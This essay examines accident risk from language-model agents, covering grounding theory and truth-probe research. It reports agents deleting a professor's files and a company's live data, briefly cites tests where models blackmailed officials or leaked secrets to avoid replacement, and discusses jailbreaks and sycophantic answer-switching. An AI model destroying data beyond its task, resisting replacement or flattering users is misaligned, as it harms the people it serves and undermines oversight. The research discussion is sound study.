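# Accident risk from large language models that lack a grounded understanding of truth and rules

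## The argument and the terms it uses

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked the AI system Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his entire current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The files were later recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, a news story of 6 November 2026.

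Nobody wanted those files gone, and asking for pages to be renumbered isn't dangerous. Some researchers think that accidents like this, with more at stake than lecture notes, are a serious risk in their own right. They argue that large language models, the programs that produce the text in Claude, ChatGPT and similar products, have no dependable grasp of what is true or of the rules people give them. People connect these models to databases, payment systems and machinery anyway, so the researchers expect a plain error to do great harm sooner or later. The argument doesn't depend on a criminal or a superintelligence (a machine far beyond human ability), though much of the writing on AI catastrophe assumes one or the other.

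### From next-word prediction to an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers in it. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To train it, developers collect an enormous body of websites, books and program code and run through it position by position. At each position an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then nudges the adjustable numbers so that this token would have been slightly more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is

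L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a sum, over every position t, of the penalty for the token xₜ given everything before it. A model that gave the actual next token a probability of one half pays a penalty of 0.69. If it gave that token one chance in a hundred, it pays 4.61.

The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose essays are largely the source of the accident argument, makes this point in GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*. He says the models analyse how words relate to one another and will give medical advice without really understanding medicine. But the formula does not prove that the models lack a link to the truth. Most of what people write about the boiling point of water is accurate, and a model that has absorbed the facts will predict such text better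 than one that has not. How far models absorb facts in this way has to be tested by experiment.

After this first stage, a model only continues text, so developers train it further on feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. In mathematics and programming, software can mark answers by checking the result or running the code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over a hundred experts, attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques applied after the initial training. One such technique lets a model use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Feedback does reward truth indirectly, since a false answer loses marks whenever the marker detects that it is false.

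A model receives its rules, such as the developer's standing instructions, in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request and any documents it has opened. Training makes its output likely to follow those rules, but nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will.

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. Ordinary software around the model gives it a list of the available tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a command to list the files in a folder, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model writes that the job is done. An agent's mistaken command takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it. The software's permissions limit what the command can do, but permission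 to edit the files in a folder often includes permission to delete them.

### Accident, misuse and misalignment

An accident, in the sense that matters here, is harm that nobody intended, arising while someone uses a system for an ordinary purpose. Misuse is different because the user means harm. In misalignment the system itself pursues a wrong aim. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, draw these lines by asking which party, if any, has bad intent. Their example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. For misalignment they imagine a system that gives confident answers which survive human scrutiny, although the system knows them to be wrong. "Mistakes" is their word for accidents, and here they picture an agent running a power grid. It is unaware that a transmission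 line needs maintenance, overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. (They have a further heading, "structural risks", for harm that comes out of the interaction of many people and systems and that no single change would have prevented.)

The line between accidents and misalignment depends on what "knows" means. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, so that misalignment includes a model with a trained-in bias, and even one that training has led to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. Their usage counts some harms that most people would call accidents as misalignment, and they accept that real cases will often be mixtures. Bengio and colleagues group the two under one top-level heading, "malfunctions", which covers both unreliability and loss of control. Asking the system may not settle what happened either. After the deletion, Claude produced an apology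 to Baude that attributed the loss to its "own carelessness", but the same process of predicting likely text generated that sentence, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

### Marcus's two essays

The argument in its present form goes back to Marcus's March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. Marcus had just signed an open letter of concern about AI from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and a colleague asked him whether it would stir up unjustified fears of superintelligence. Marcus replied that he still thought language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he used for the prospect of superintelligent machines beyond human control. But he argued that a system did not have to be superintelligent to create serious problems. He coined the term "MAI risk" for the nearer danger from "mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely used.

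Marcus meant wide use to cover both the number of people who rely on the software and the software's access to the world. His example of access was Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any software tool. He wrote that the critical variable was power more than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access.

The essay up to this point is, or could be, about accidents, but much of the rest concerns misuse. Marcus describes a test in which a language model tricked a person into solving a Captcha (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), and concludes that such a model could create mayhem "in the hands of a bad actor". He quotes Europol, the European Union's police agency, on fraud, impersonation and propaganda. In his scenario for mass death, terrorists use language models and might set off a nuclear war or release a pathogen,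 and he urges readers to think harder about what criminals might do. He also declines to estimate how likely any of this is. The accident argument's central variable, access, is therefore in the essay, but there is very little evidence in it that unintended errors are what people should fear.

Marcus comes closer in *LLMs*, a June 2025 essay, where he writes that deploying language models as agents is "an accident waiting to happen". He claims that the models confabulate constantly. His example is a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her own work and got one falsehood after another, probably because the program had never opened the web pages it claimed to have read. Marcus refuses to call this lying because, he argues, language models have no intentions; they put words together to fit a context. He grants that newer models would probably have done better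 in that conversation, though they still make other kinds of errors. He also writes that Claude does not really understand the instructions it gets and cannot keep to them.

The evidence Marcus cites for this second claim bears on whether models follow rules, but it doesn't include anyone being hurt while using a system for an ordinary purpose. He cites users who coaxed Claude into helping with biological weapons against its standing instructions, which is misuse. He also cites tests by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to avoid replacement or reach a goal. By the definitions above, that behavior is misalignment, or at least looks like it, and Anthropic had not then seen it in real deployments.

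Marcus has kept making the argument since, but his emphasis has changed. In 2025 he favoured a new kind of AI that would obey instructions. That December, Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reported that he still linked the problem to the models' lack of world models (internal representations of how things stand, kept up to date and used to predict and decide). By October 2026 he wanted a quicker remedy, a recall. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, compared such agents to a car with defective brakes. A month later Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, wrote that the issue was whether anyone could control the models and whether they were free to roam the internet, rather than whether they were "powerful", a word he finds vague.

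### The four premises

Taken apart, the argument rests on four claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Language models have no dependable link to what is true.
2. They have no dependable hold on the rules that people give them.
3. These gaps cause harmful errors.
4. People give models enough access for such errors to be serious.

Either of the models' failings, over truth or over rules, would be enough to start the argument, but the claims about cause and access are both necessary. The argument uses the word "dependable" because only the weaker claim is plausible, since models plainly answer most easy questions correctly and follow most instructions. The dispute is over whether they still do so when the wording changes, when the subject is unusual, or when nothing outside the model checks the result.

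The causal premise is easy to overlook because a model's misunderstanding seems to explain the damage it does. In Baude's case, Claude may have been wrong about which files were where, which would be a failure to grasp the truth, or it may have been told to leave other files alone and failed to do so. But a careless script written by a human assistant can also delete a folder, and then the better explanation is that the software could delete files without asking. The same dispute became public in April 2026, when Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane held the AI agent responsible, but *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane.

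The most direct opposition to the argument concerns access. Shah and colleagues think AI mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, meaning harm to humanity on a significant scale, so they leave mistakes out of their plan. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI mistakes. They concede that this record is partly due to their high bar for "severe". They list four remedies: making the systems more capable, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, putting a "shield" in front of it that verifies the safety of each action, and deploying it in stages. The last three limit what an error can affect, so the reassurance holds only where somebody has put such limits in place.

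### What the strongest models can do

The remaining remedy, greater capability, has arrived faster than almost anyone expected. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It carried a prize of a million dollars, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

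Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

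"Mediocre" no longer sensibly describes systems that can contribute to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the accident argument will fail if it depends on that word. Marcus himself called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after it was announced. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, adds two reservations. A brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that at least hundreds of people built over years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable.

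A calculation illustrates his point about checking. Suppose each attempt a model makes at a proof step independently has a 1% chance of being valid. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one valid step is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and a checker that never passes a bad step discards all the failures. The finished proof is then correct, whatever the model's error rate. People's confidence in the Riemann proof rests on such checkers. The proof would run to some 60,000 pages in ordinary language (the figure of 250,000 that Marcus repeats was a joke by Alpöge), and human mathematicians can barely follow it (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Lean enforces the rules as well as the truth, because it rejects illegal steps. An agent working in a professor's folders has no such checker unless someone builds one, so a mistaken deletion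 takes effect instead of being discarded like an invalid proof step.

This defence has a limit, because blind guessing would not produce 17 million lines of valid mathematics, even with a perfect filter. The proof is therefore evidence against the extreme view that language models merely shuffle words without any grasp of what follows from what. It leaves open whether that grasp extends to drug doses or to which database is the live one. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems excelled at expert-level mathematics but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long task. Some of those weaknesses may since have gone, but the unevenness seems to have persisted. The Riemann proof and the news of Baude's missing syllabus both came in November 2026, and both involved a system called Claude,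 though not necessarily the same version.

A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes at any given task, as Shah and colleagues expect, but people will also give it harder tasks, wider permissions and less supervision, because they hand work to whatever seems able to do it. Nobody would have given a program access to a year of lecture notes if it could not reliably write a paragraph.

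## What it takes for a model's words to refer to the world

People were asking whether a machine's words could refer to anything long before language models existed. In 1990, when many AI programs still manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how such symbols could mean something to the program itself, and not only to the people who read its output.

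Suppose someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings to look up, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. An adult might eventually work out what the characters mean by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, as cryptologists have done with ancient languages. A person learning Chinese as a first language would have nothing to draw on, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in the same position.

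Harnad proposed connecting words to the world through the senses. A system would need internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, and a learned detector for the features that distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey. The word "horse" would then name whatever the detector picks out, and the system could define further words using words like that one. A language model trained only on text has no sensors, so by Harnad's standard its words connect only to other words.

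### The octopus

Thirty years later Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the problem into an argument about language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They take meaning to be a relation between language and something outside it,

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to get across. To understand a sentence is to recover i from e. A model trained on text alone sees only the first half of each pair, and Bender and Koller argue that no quantity of first halves will supply the second.

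In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

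Small talk goes well. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. The octopus has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when a message contained words like these. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies all of the reply's meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To help her, the octopus would have to connect words to real things, which it can't do. A would see through the deception at this point if she survived. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

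This has aged badly as a forecast. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that later models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. Bender and Koller could reply that plausible text still isn't meaning, but they also claimed that a sensitive enough test would expose a system trained only on form, and the catapult was one of their tests. Their argument is also narrower than people tend to remember, because it covers only systems that learn from form alone. They grant that unit tests, which state what a piece of code should output for a given input, could give a learner partial grounding if it had the means to interpret them. The products in use are also trained on feedback, which adds something besides form, so the impossibility argument does not strictly apply to them.

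Like the octopus, B can't see the bear. B knows what sticks and bears are, which the octopus doesn't, but B wouldn't know how long these sticks are or how close this bear has come. The thought experiment is about the meanings of words, and a helper who knew all the meanings could still give A fatal advice.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's problem for systems that compute with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They call the new version the vector grounding problem. Much of the argument over it, they think, comes from people using "grounding" for different things, and they separate five:

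- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about: "Paris" picks out the city of Paris.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perception and movement: "football" goes with the sight of a pitch and the action of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words: a bachelor is an unmarried male.
- Communicative grounding connects two speakers' uses of a word: one asks the other to repeat a garbled sentence until they agree on what it meant.
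- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information: MYCIN, a program from the 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, looked up a patient's symptoms in a base of medical rules and facts.

Only referential grounding, they argue, connects representations to the world, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another. Harnad's own solution has the same problem, since a stored image of a horse is another internal state, and something still has to make it an image *of* horses. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) is harsher and classes the other four as descriptions of grounding, formulated in language, rather than kinds of grounding.

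Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of how brain states can be about things. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution or learning must have kept the state *because* it carried that information. The second condition gives the state a function, which it can perform badly. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent fire. But certain cells in the visual brain have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent when an optical illusion activates them and no edge is there.

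They think language models can satisfy both conditions. People who live in the world wrote the training text, so the text carries information about the world indirectly. Most people also know about uranium only indirectly, yet we accept that their remarks are about uranium. Models can meet the condition about history when developers train them on rankings of which answers are more accurate, because the internal states that survive this training do so partly because they track facts. More tentatively, the pair argue that next-word prediction alone can sometimes be enough. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, and it developed an internal record of the board. When the researchers altered that record to switch a piece to the other side, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

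The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod makes the obvious objection that a late and fairly marginal stage of training can't be what separates a model that means something from one that doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a model is and whether it means anything are separate matters, and that even simple organisms have meaningful internal states. Their answer is consistent, but if meaning has so little to do with performance, finding out whether a model has it tells someone worried about accidents little about how the model will perform.

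### Inherited and borrowed meaning

Other defences of the models don't rely on a theory of selection. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. On this view, a model that has the relations right has captured an important part of meaning, regardless of its contact with the things themselves. The idea works well for a word like "and", whose meaning consists almost entirely of the inferences it allows. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it works for few other words, since "and", unlike "uranium", doesn't stand for anything in the world.

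Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen start from the fact that people can refer to someone they have never met, such as Napoleon, because the name has come down through a community whose use of it goes back to him. The strings in a model's training data have the same kind of history, so a model's "Napoleon" may refer to him too. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this but argues that the history explains only why a word keeps its referent. How a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas depends on the numerical structure it developed in training. Rhee therefore allows models only a derivative form of reference.

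The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that nobody can tell from the training method whether a model's representations have the right structure, so researchers have to examine the representations themselves. Examples of such work include the Othello experiment and attempts to find out whether a model's internal states separate true statements from false ones.

The sceptics have had a new formulation since late 2025. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. Let h be a person's situation: what the person already knows and is trying to find out. Then P_human(h) is the set of propositions that a well-informed human could draw from reliable content in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound when

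P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

meaning that it asserts nothing a well-informed human couldn't have got from the sources. (Sound answers can still be false, if the sources are.) The human side of their diagram has one more arrow, called experience, which runs directly from the person to the world. The model's side has no such arrow. It has only text that people have already connected to things, and Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it.

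It is debatable how much a model loses by borrowing its words' connections to the world. People borrow most of theirs too, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that borrowed connections still count. But a person who has borrowed the word "snow" can look out of the window to check whether it is snowing. A model's lack of a direct connection therefore limits its ability to make that check more than it affects what "snow" means.

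### An agent that doesn't know which database it has

Referential grounding is the only one of these kinds of grounding that reaches the world, but it seems to do very little to prevent accidents. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what use it is if Coelho Mollo and Millière won't treat it as evidence of understanding. One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's own thought experiments shows why it matters so little for accidents. They imagine a model whose random, untrained numbers happen to match those of a trained model exactly. By their account, the copy has no referential grounding because it has no history. Yet its outputs would have the same probabilities as the trained model's, so it would delete the same files just as often. They also say that a grounded model may be inaccurate and prone to hallucination.

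For example, an engineer might ask an agent to delete some old test records. Companies commonly keep a production database, which holds the live data that customers depend on, alongside copies for testing. The agent can correctly define "production database" and explain why no one should experiment on it. But its commands go to an address set in a configuration file it hasn't opened, and that address is the production database's.

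Relational grounding is complete here but doesn't help, because the definition is the same whichever database the agent is connected to. Reference doesn't help either. The agent's phrase "production database" may well refer to production databases, by inheritance or by training, and if the agent reports that it is deleting rows from the test database, those words refer to the test database. But the command goes to the production database, and no theory of reference corrects that mismatch. Sensorimotor grounding would help only if the two databases looked different, and a good test copy looks just like the original.

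Communicative grounding helps. The engineer said "the database" and meant the test copy, and a colleague who wasn't sure which database that was might have asked. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models have no stable representation of the common ground, the shared understanding that people in a conversation rely on. That may be too sweeping, since the model's input includes a record of the conversation so far, though that record is incomplete because people seldom type what they take for granted. Agreement doesn't guarantee safety either, since the engineer and the agent may share a false belief about where the connection leads. Epistemic grounding also helps if the company has a current document listing which address belongs to which database, and the agent compares it with the address it is using.

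The model lacks a fact about the current session. Knowledge of what a word means carries over from one session to the next, and a model can learn much of it from text. But the situation differs each time, and someone may have set it up after training ended. Marcus's complaint about missing world models applies here, because a model could have excellent general knowledge of databases and still have no up-to-date information about the one in this session.

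Floridi and colleagues have a formula that puts the point exactly, although they devised it for ambiguous questions. Different situations can lead people to type the same prompt. To be safe under all of them, a model may assert only what belongs to

⋂ P_human(h), taken over every situation h that produces that prompt.

Suppose two engineers type the same request, one connected to the test database and the other to production, and each knows which one they are using. "This is the test database" is only in the first engineer's set, and "This is the production database" is only in the second's, so neither statement is in the intersection. The agent isn't entitled to assert either one from the prompt alone, so it should check which database it is connected to.

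Better statistics can't replace checking. Suppose 97 of every 100 such requests come from sessions on a test copy. An agent that has learned this proportion perfectly and always acts on the likelier reading will wipe live data in the other three. More training text could make the estimate of that proportion more accurate, but it couldn't show which kind of session the agent is in.

People, too, can know what a word means but lack the facts they need to apply it correctly. A doctor on her first night at a new hospital knows what a penicillin allergy is, but she has to read a patient's chart to find out whether he has one. An engineer who knows what a database is can still type a command into the wrong one of two identical windows. So an agent's deletion of live data is, by itself, poor evidence that its words lack meaning. The first premise of the accident argument, that models have no dependable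 link to what is true, is more plausible as a claim about particular present facts than as a claim about language. The problem is then a practical one, and the remedy depends on whether nobody gave the agent the fact, the agent's information went out of date, or the agent didn't use a fact that was in its input. Readers of reports about real database deletions need to consider all three possibilities.

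### What images, search and tools add

Few leading systems are now text-only. Images connect words with how things look. CLIP, an image-and-text model released in 2021, learned by matching pictures with their captions. This gave it some sensorimotor grounding, but it learned only from pictures people had taken and captions people had written. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. For accident risk, it matters more whether an image shows the present scene. Training on a million screenshots teaches a model what database software looks like, but one screenshot of the engineer's own screen may show the name of the server. That screenshot still shows only what was on the screen when it was taken.

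Search gives a model facts that are missing from its training data, including newer ones. This is epistemic grounding, and it is only as reliable as the documents it finds. A public web search can find instructions for telling a production database from a test copy, but not which of the two an agent is about to change. The company's internal documents might contain that information, but it may be out of date if someone has moved the database since they were written.

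Tools make the biggest difference to whether a model's words refer to the world. An agent with a command line can query the database server for its name and get the answer from the server rather than from someone's description of it. This at least partly replaces the experience arrow that Floridi and colleagues leave out of the model's route. The answer is still text that the model has to interpret, but a human engineer at the same terminal also gets only text.

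Robots may go further in connecting words to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, looking back at their paper in 2026, single out systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images and language together with the robot's own movements. Some of the internal states in such a system survive training because they help the robot bring about a result in the world. They think that merely attaching a language model to a robot body wouldn't do this. They also ask whether an agent's content belongs to the model or to the whole system of model, memory and tools. This question has practical importance in the database case. The surrounding software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, has the production address and sends every command there, but the text in front of the model may never mention it. The system as a whole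 contains the fact that would have prevented the deletion, but that fact has no influence on the decision.

A tool provides information only when an agent calls it. An agent that has already assumed it is working on the test copy of a database most needs to check the server's name, but the assumption gives it no reason to. The next thing it observes will be the result of its own command. An agent can learn well from that feedback when the mistake is a failed search or a program that won't run, because it can try again. After a deletion, the feedback may be a count of the rows removed, and whether anyone can recover them depends on the backups.

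## Whether models represent what is true

Arguments about grounding can't settle whether a model keeps track of which statements are true. Ellie Pavlick advised examining the representations themselves, and researchers have been doing this for truth since at least 2023. The complaint that a model "doesn't know what is true" can mean that it has no internal information separating true statements from false ones, that it has this information but writes something false anyway, or that it confuses what is true with what its user believes. Each of these problems would need a different fix, and the evidence on them is mixed.

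### Training a truth probe

For each token in a sentence, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A truth probe is a simple classifier designed to distinguish true statements from false ones using only those numbers.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, took 1,594 short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran these through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model (one whose internals anyone can download). At each statement's final full stop they recorded the 4,096 numbers that a given layer produced, and subtracted the average over all the training statements. Call the result h. They then fitted a list of 4,096 weights, w, so that

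p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

came out as near as possible to 1 for true statements and to 0 for false ones. They fitted the weights on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The list w is called a truth direction, because the probe's verdict depends on how far the activations lie along it.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

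A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can pick out a signal that correlates with truth in that set of statements. It doesn't show that the model uses the signal. The signal also may not be truth itself, because the researchers supply the labels and the fitting procedure will use any cue that predicts them.

### From one direction to many

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that true and false statements separate along a straight line in a model's activations, and that the same line works across topics and sentence structures. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that another group's probes failed on sentences containing "not".

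Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama, a probe fitted on affirmative statements about cities scored almost perfectly on other affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones. The probe may have been detecting whether the city and the country belong together, since "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true although Paris and Australia don't match. By the middle layers, the reversal disappears and one probe works for both forms. So the line Marks and Tegmark describe exists, but a researcher who looks in the wrong layer will find something else and may mistake it for truth.

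Probes fail again on harder statements. One test used sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe fitted on the two-city version scored 0.57 on these, barely above guessing, while a probe fitted on five-city sentences scored 0.82. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" in front of simple facts, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. But with the question added, probes fitted on sums carried over better to facts about cities.

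*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of truth in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. Probes fitted on any one type also worked well on the others, which is hard to explain if the model has only memorised facts topic by topic.

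They then tried the probes on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to please the user. They first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its initial answers. They then asked again with a made-up biography attached, in which the user had, say, a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and favoured a particular option. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes fitted on the five types of truth scored about 0.55 on these cases. The probes did no better when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected a false statement.

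A probe fitted on all these kinds of data at once did well on all of them. The information is present even in the sycophantic cases, but a probe fitted only on textbook facts doesn't detect it. Training after next-word prediction seems to make this worse. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes fitted on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy before that stage and 0.62 after it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality. Using such probes to monitor a deployed model is difficult because nobody can list in advance the kinds of falsehood it will produce.

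### Truth or plausibility

True sentences are mostly also likely ones, at least in the text that models learn from, so a truth probe might be measuring how likely a statement is. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) rely heavily on truth probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* and concede that these may track coherence or likelihood instead of truth.

To separate truth from probability, a researcher needs false statements to which the model assigns a higher probability than true ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes one way to get them, by filling the prompt with examples that make a wrong answer the more probable continuation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) raises a related concern. If the model answers truthfully in every example used to train a probe, the correct answer always matches the model's output, so researchers can't tell which of the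 two the probe has learned. The paper's remedy is to include deceptive examples in the training data from the start.

The negated city sentences are some evidence against the plausibility objection, because "Paris is not in Australia" is a strange thing to write and mid-layer probes still classify it correctly. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2026) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, whether or not it is true. One class of false answers in the study looks much like correct answers inside the model, and standard detectors miss it. The plausibility objection predicts this, and these are probably the errors that people would most like to catch.

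### How little the activations add

If a model's activations held a truth signal that its output did not reflect, developers could read the signal and block false answers. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports finding such a signal. Using fifty sample questions, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. They used the resulting direction to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite confident mistakes, and by 13.4 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

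However, the comparison used a rather crude measure of the output, the probability that the model gave to the text of each option. When a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions, using the direction to pick the best of five answers slightly lowered accuracy, from 36.0% to 35.3%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to having fitted the direction on short answers, whereas the model's own answers were longer and more varied.

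Studies that use more of the information in the output find that activations have a smaller advantage. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a good output-based predictor of errors raised its AUROC slightly, by 0.0016 to 0.0596. Carmichael (2026) calculated in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for output confidence removes an average of 60.3% of the signal in activation probes across 14 models.

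Probes of a model's activations are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses a puzzle in which the model judges a claim about where an ant ends up after walking on a grid. On short walks a probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59, so the model had partly worked out the answer without showing it. On long walks both were close to chance. In ordinary written answers, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that, for less common economic statistics, activations often give better estimates than the model's text.

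When a model gets a fact wrong in its output, its internal representation of that fact often seems to be wrong too. This makes accidents harder to catch by reading the model's activations. It also means that many factual errors don't fit the popular view that a model represents the truth internally but outputs something else.

A model's activations reveal fairly well whether it has an answer at all. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports a probe that reads the activations before the model has written a word. In three open models, it separated questions the model could answer from ones it got wrong in all eight attempts, with scores between 0.89 and 0.95. Question length predicted almost nothing, so the probe wasn't relying on it.

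### Bullshit and careless speech

A model might have all this information and still not be guided by it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit to programs like ChatGPT. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, and so may well say something true. They argue that these programs cannot be concerned with truth and that their designers built them to produce text that merely looks as if it aims at truth. They therefore reject both "hallucination" and "lie" as words for the programs' false statements. They call output produced without regard for truth "soft bullshit" and reserve "hard bullshit" for cases with an active attempt to deceive.

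Frankfurt was writing about people, and *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* questions whether his concept of bullshit applies to software. *The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids this problem by treating bullshit as a way of producing statements. Any process rewarded for sounding convincing regardless of the facts then counts as bullshit, without assuming that the machine has an attitude toward the truth. This makes the claim testable by examining what training rewards and what drives the output.

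Truth probes alone do not refute the claim that language models are bullshitters. A bullshitter may know what is true, so finding that information inside a model does not show that the model's output depends on it. Testing this requires changing the information and observing the output. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. When they pushed the activations along truth directions specific to one domain, the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one rose by about 5% on average. Pushing along the most general direction lowered it by about 7%. Where the model had initially preferred the wrong answer, the pushes made hardly any difference. These results suggest that domain-specific truth information influences the model's output weakly, and that the general truth signal, which transfers well across domains, may not have this role.

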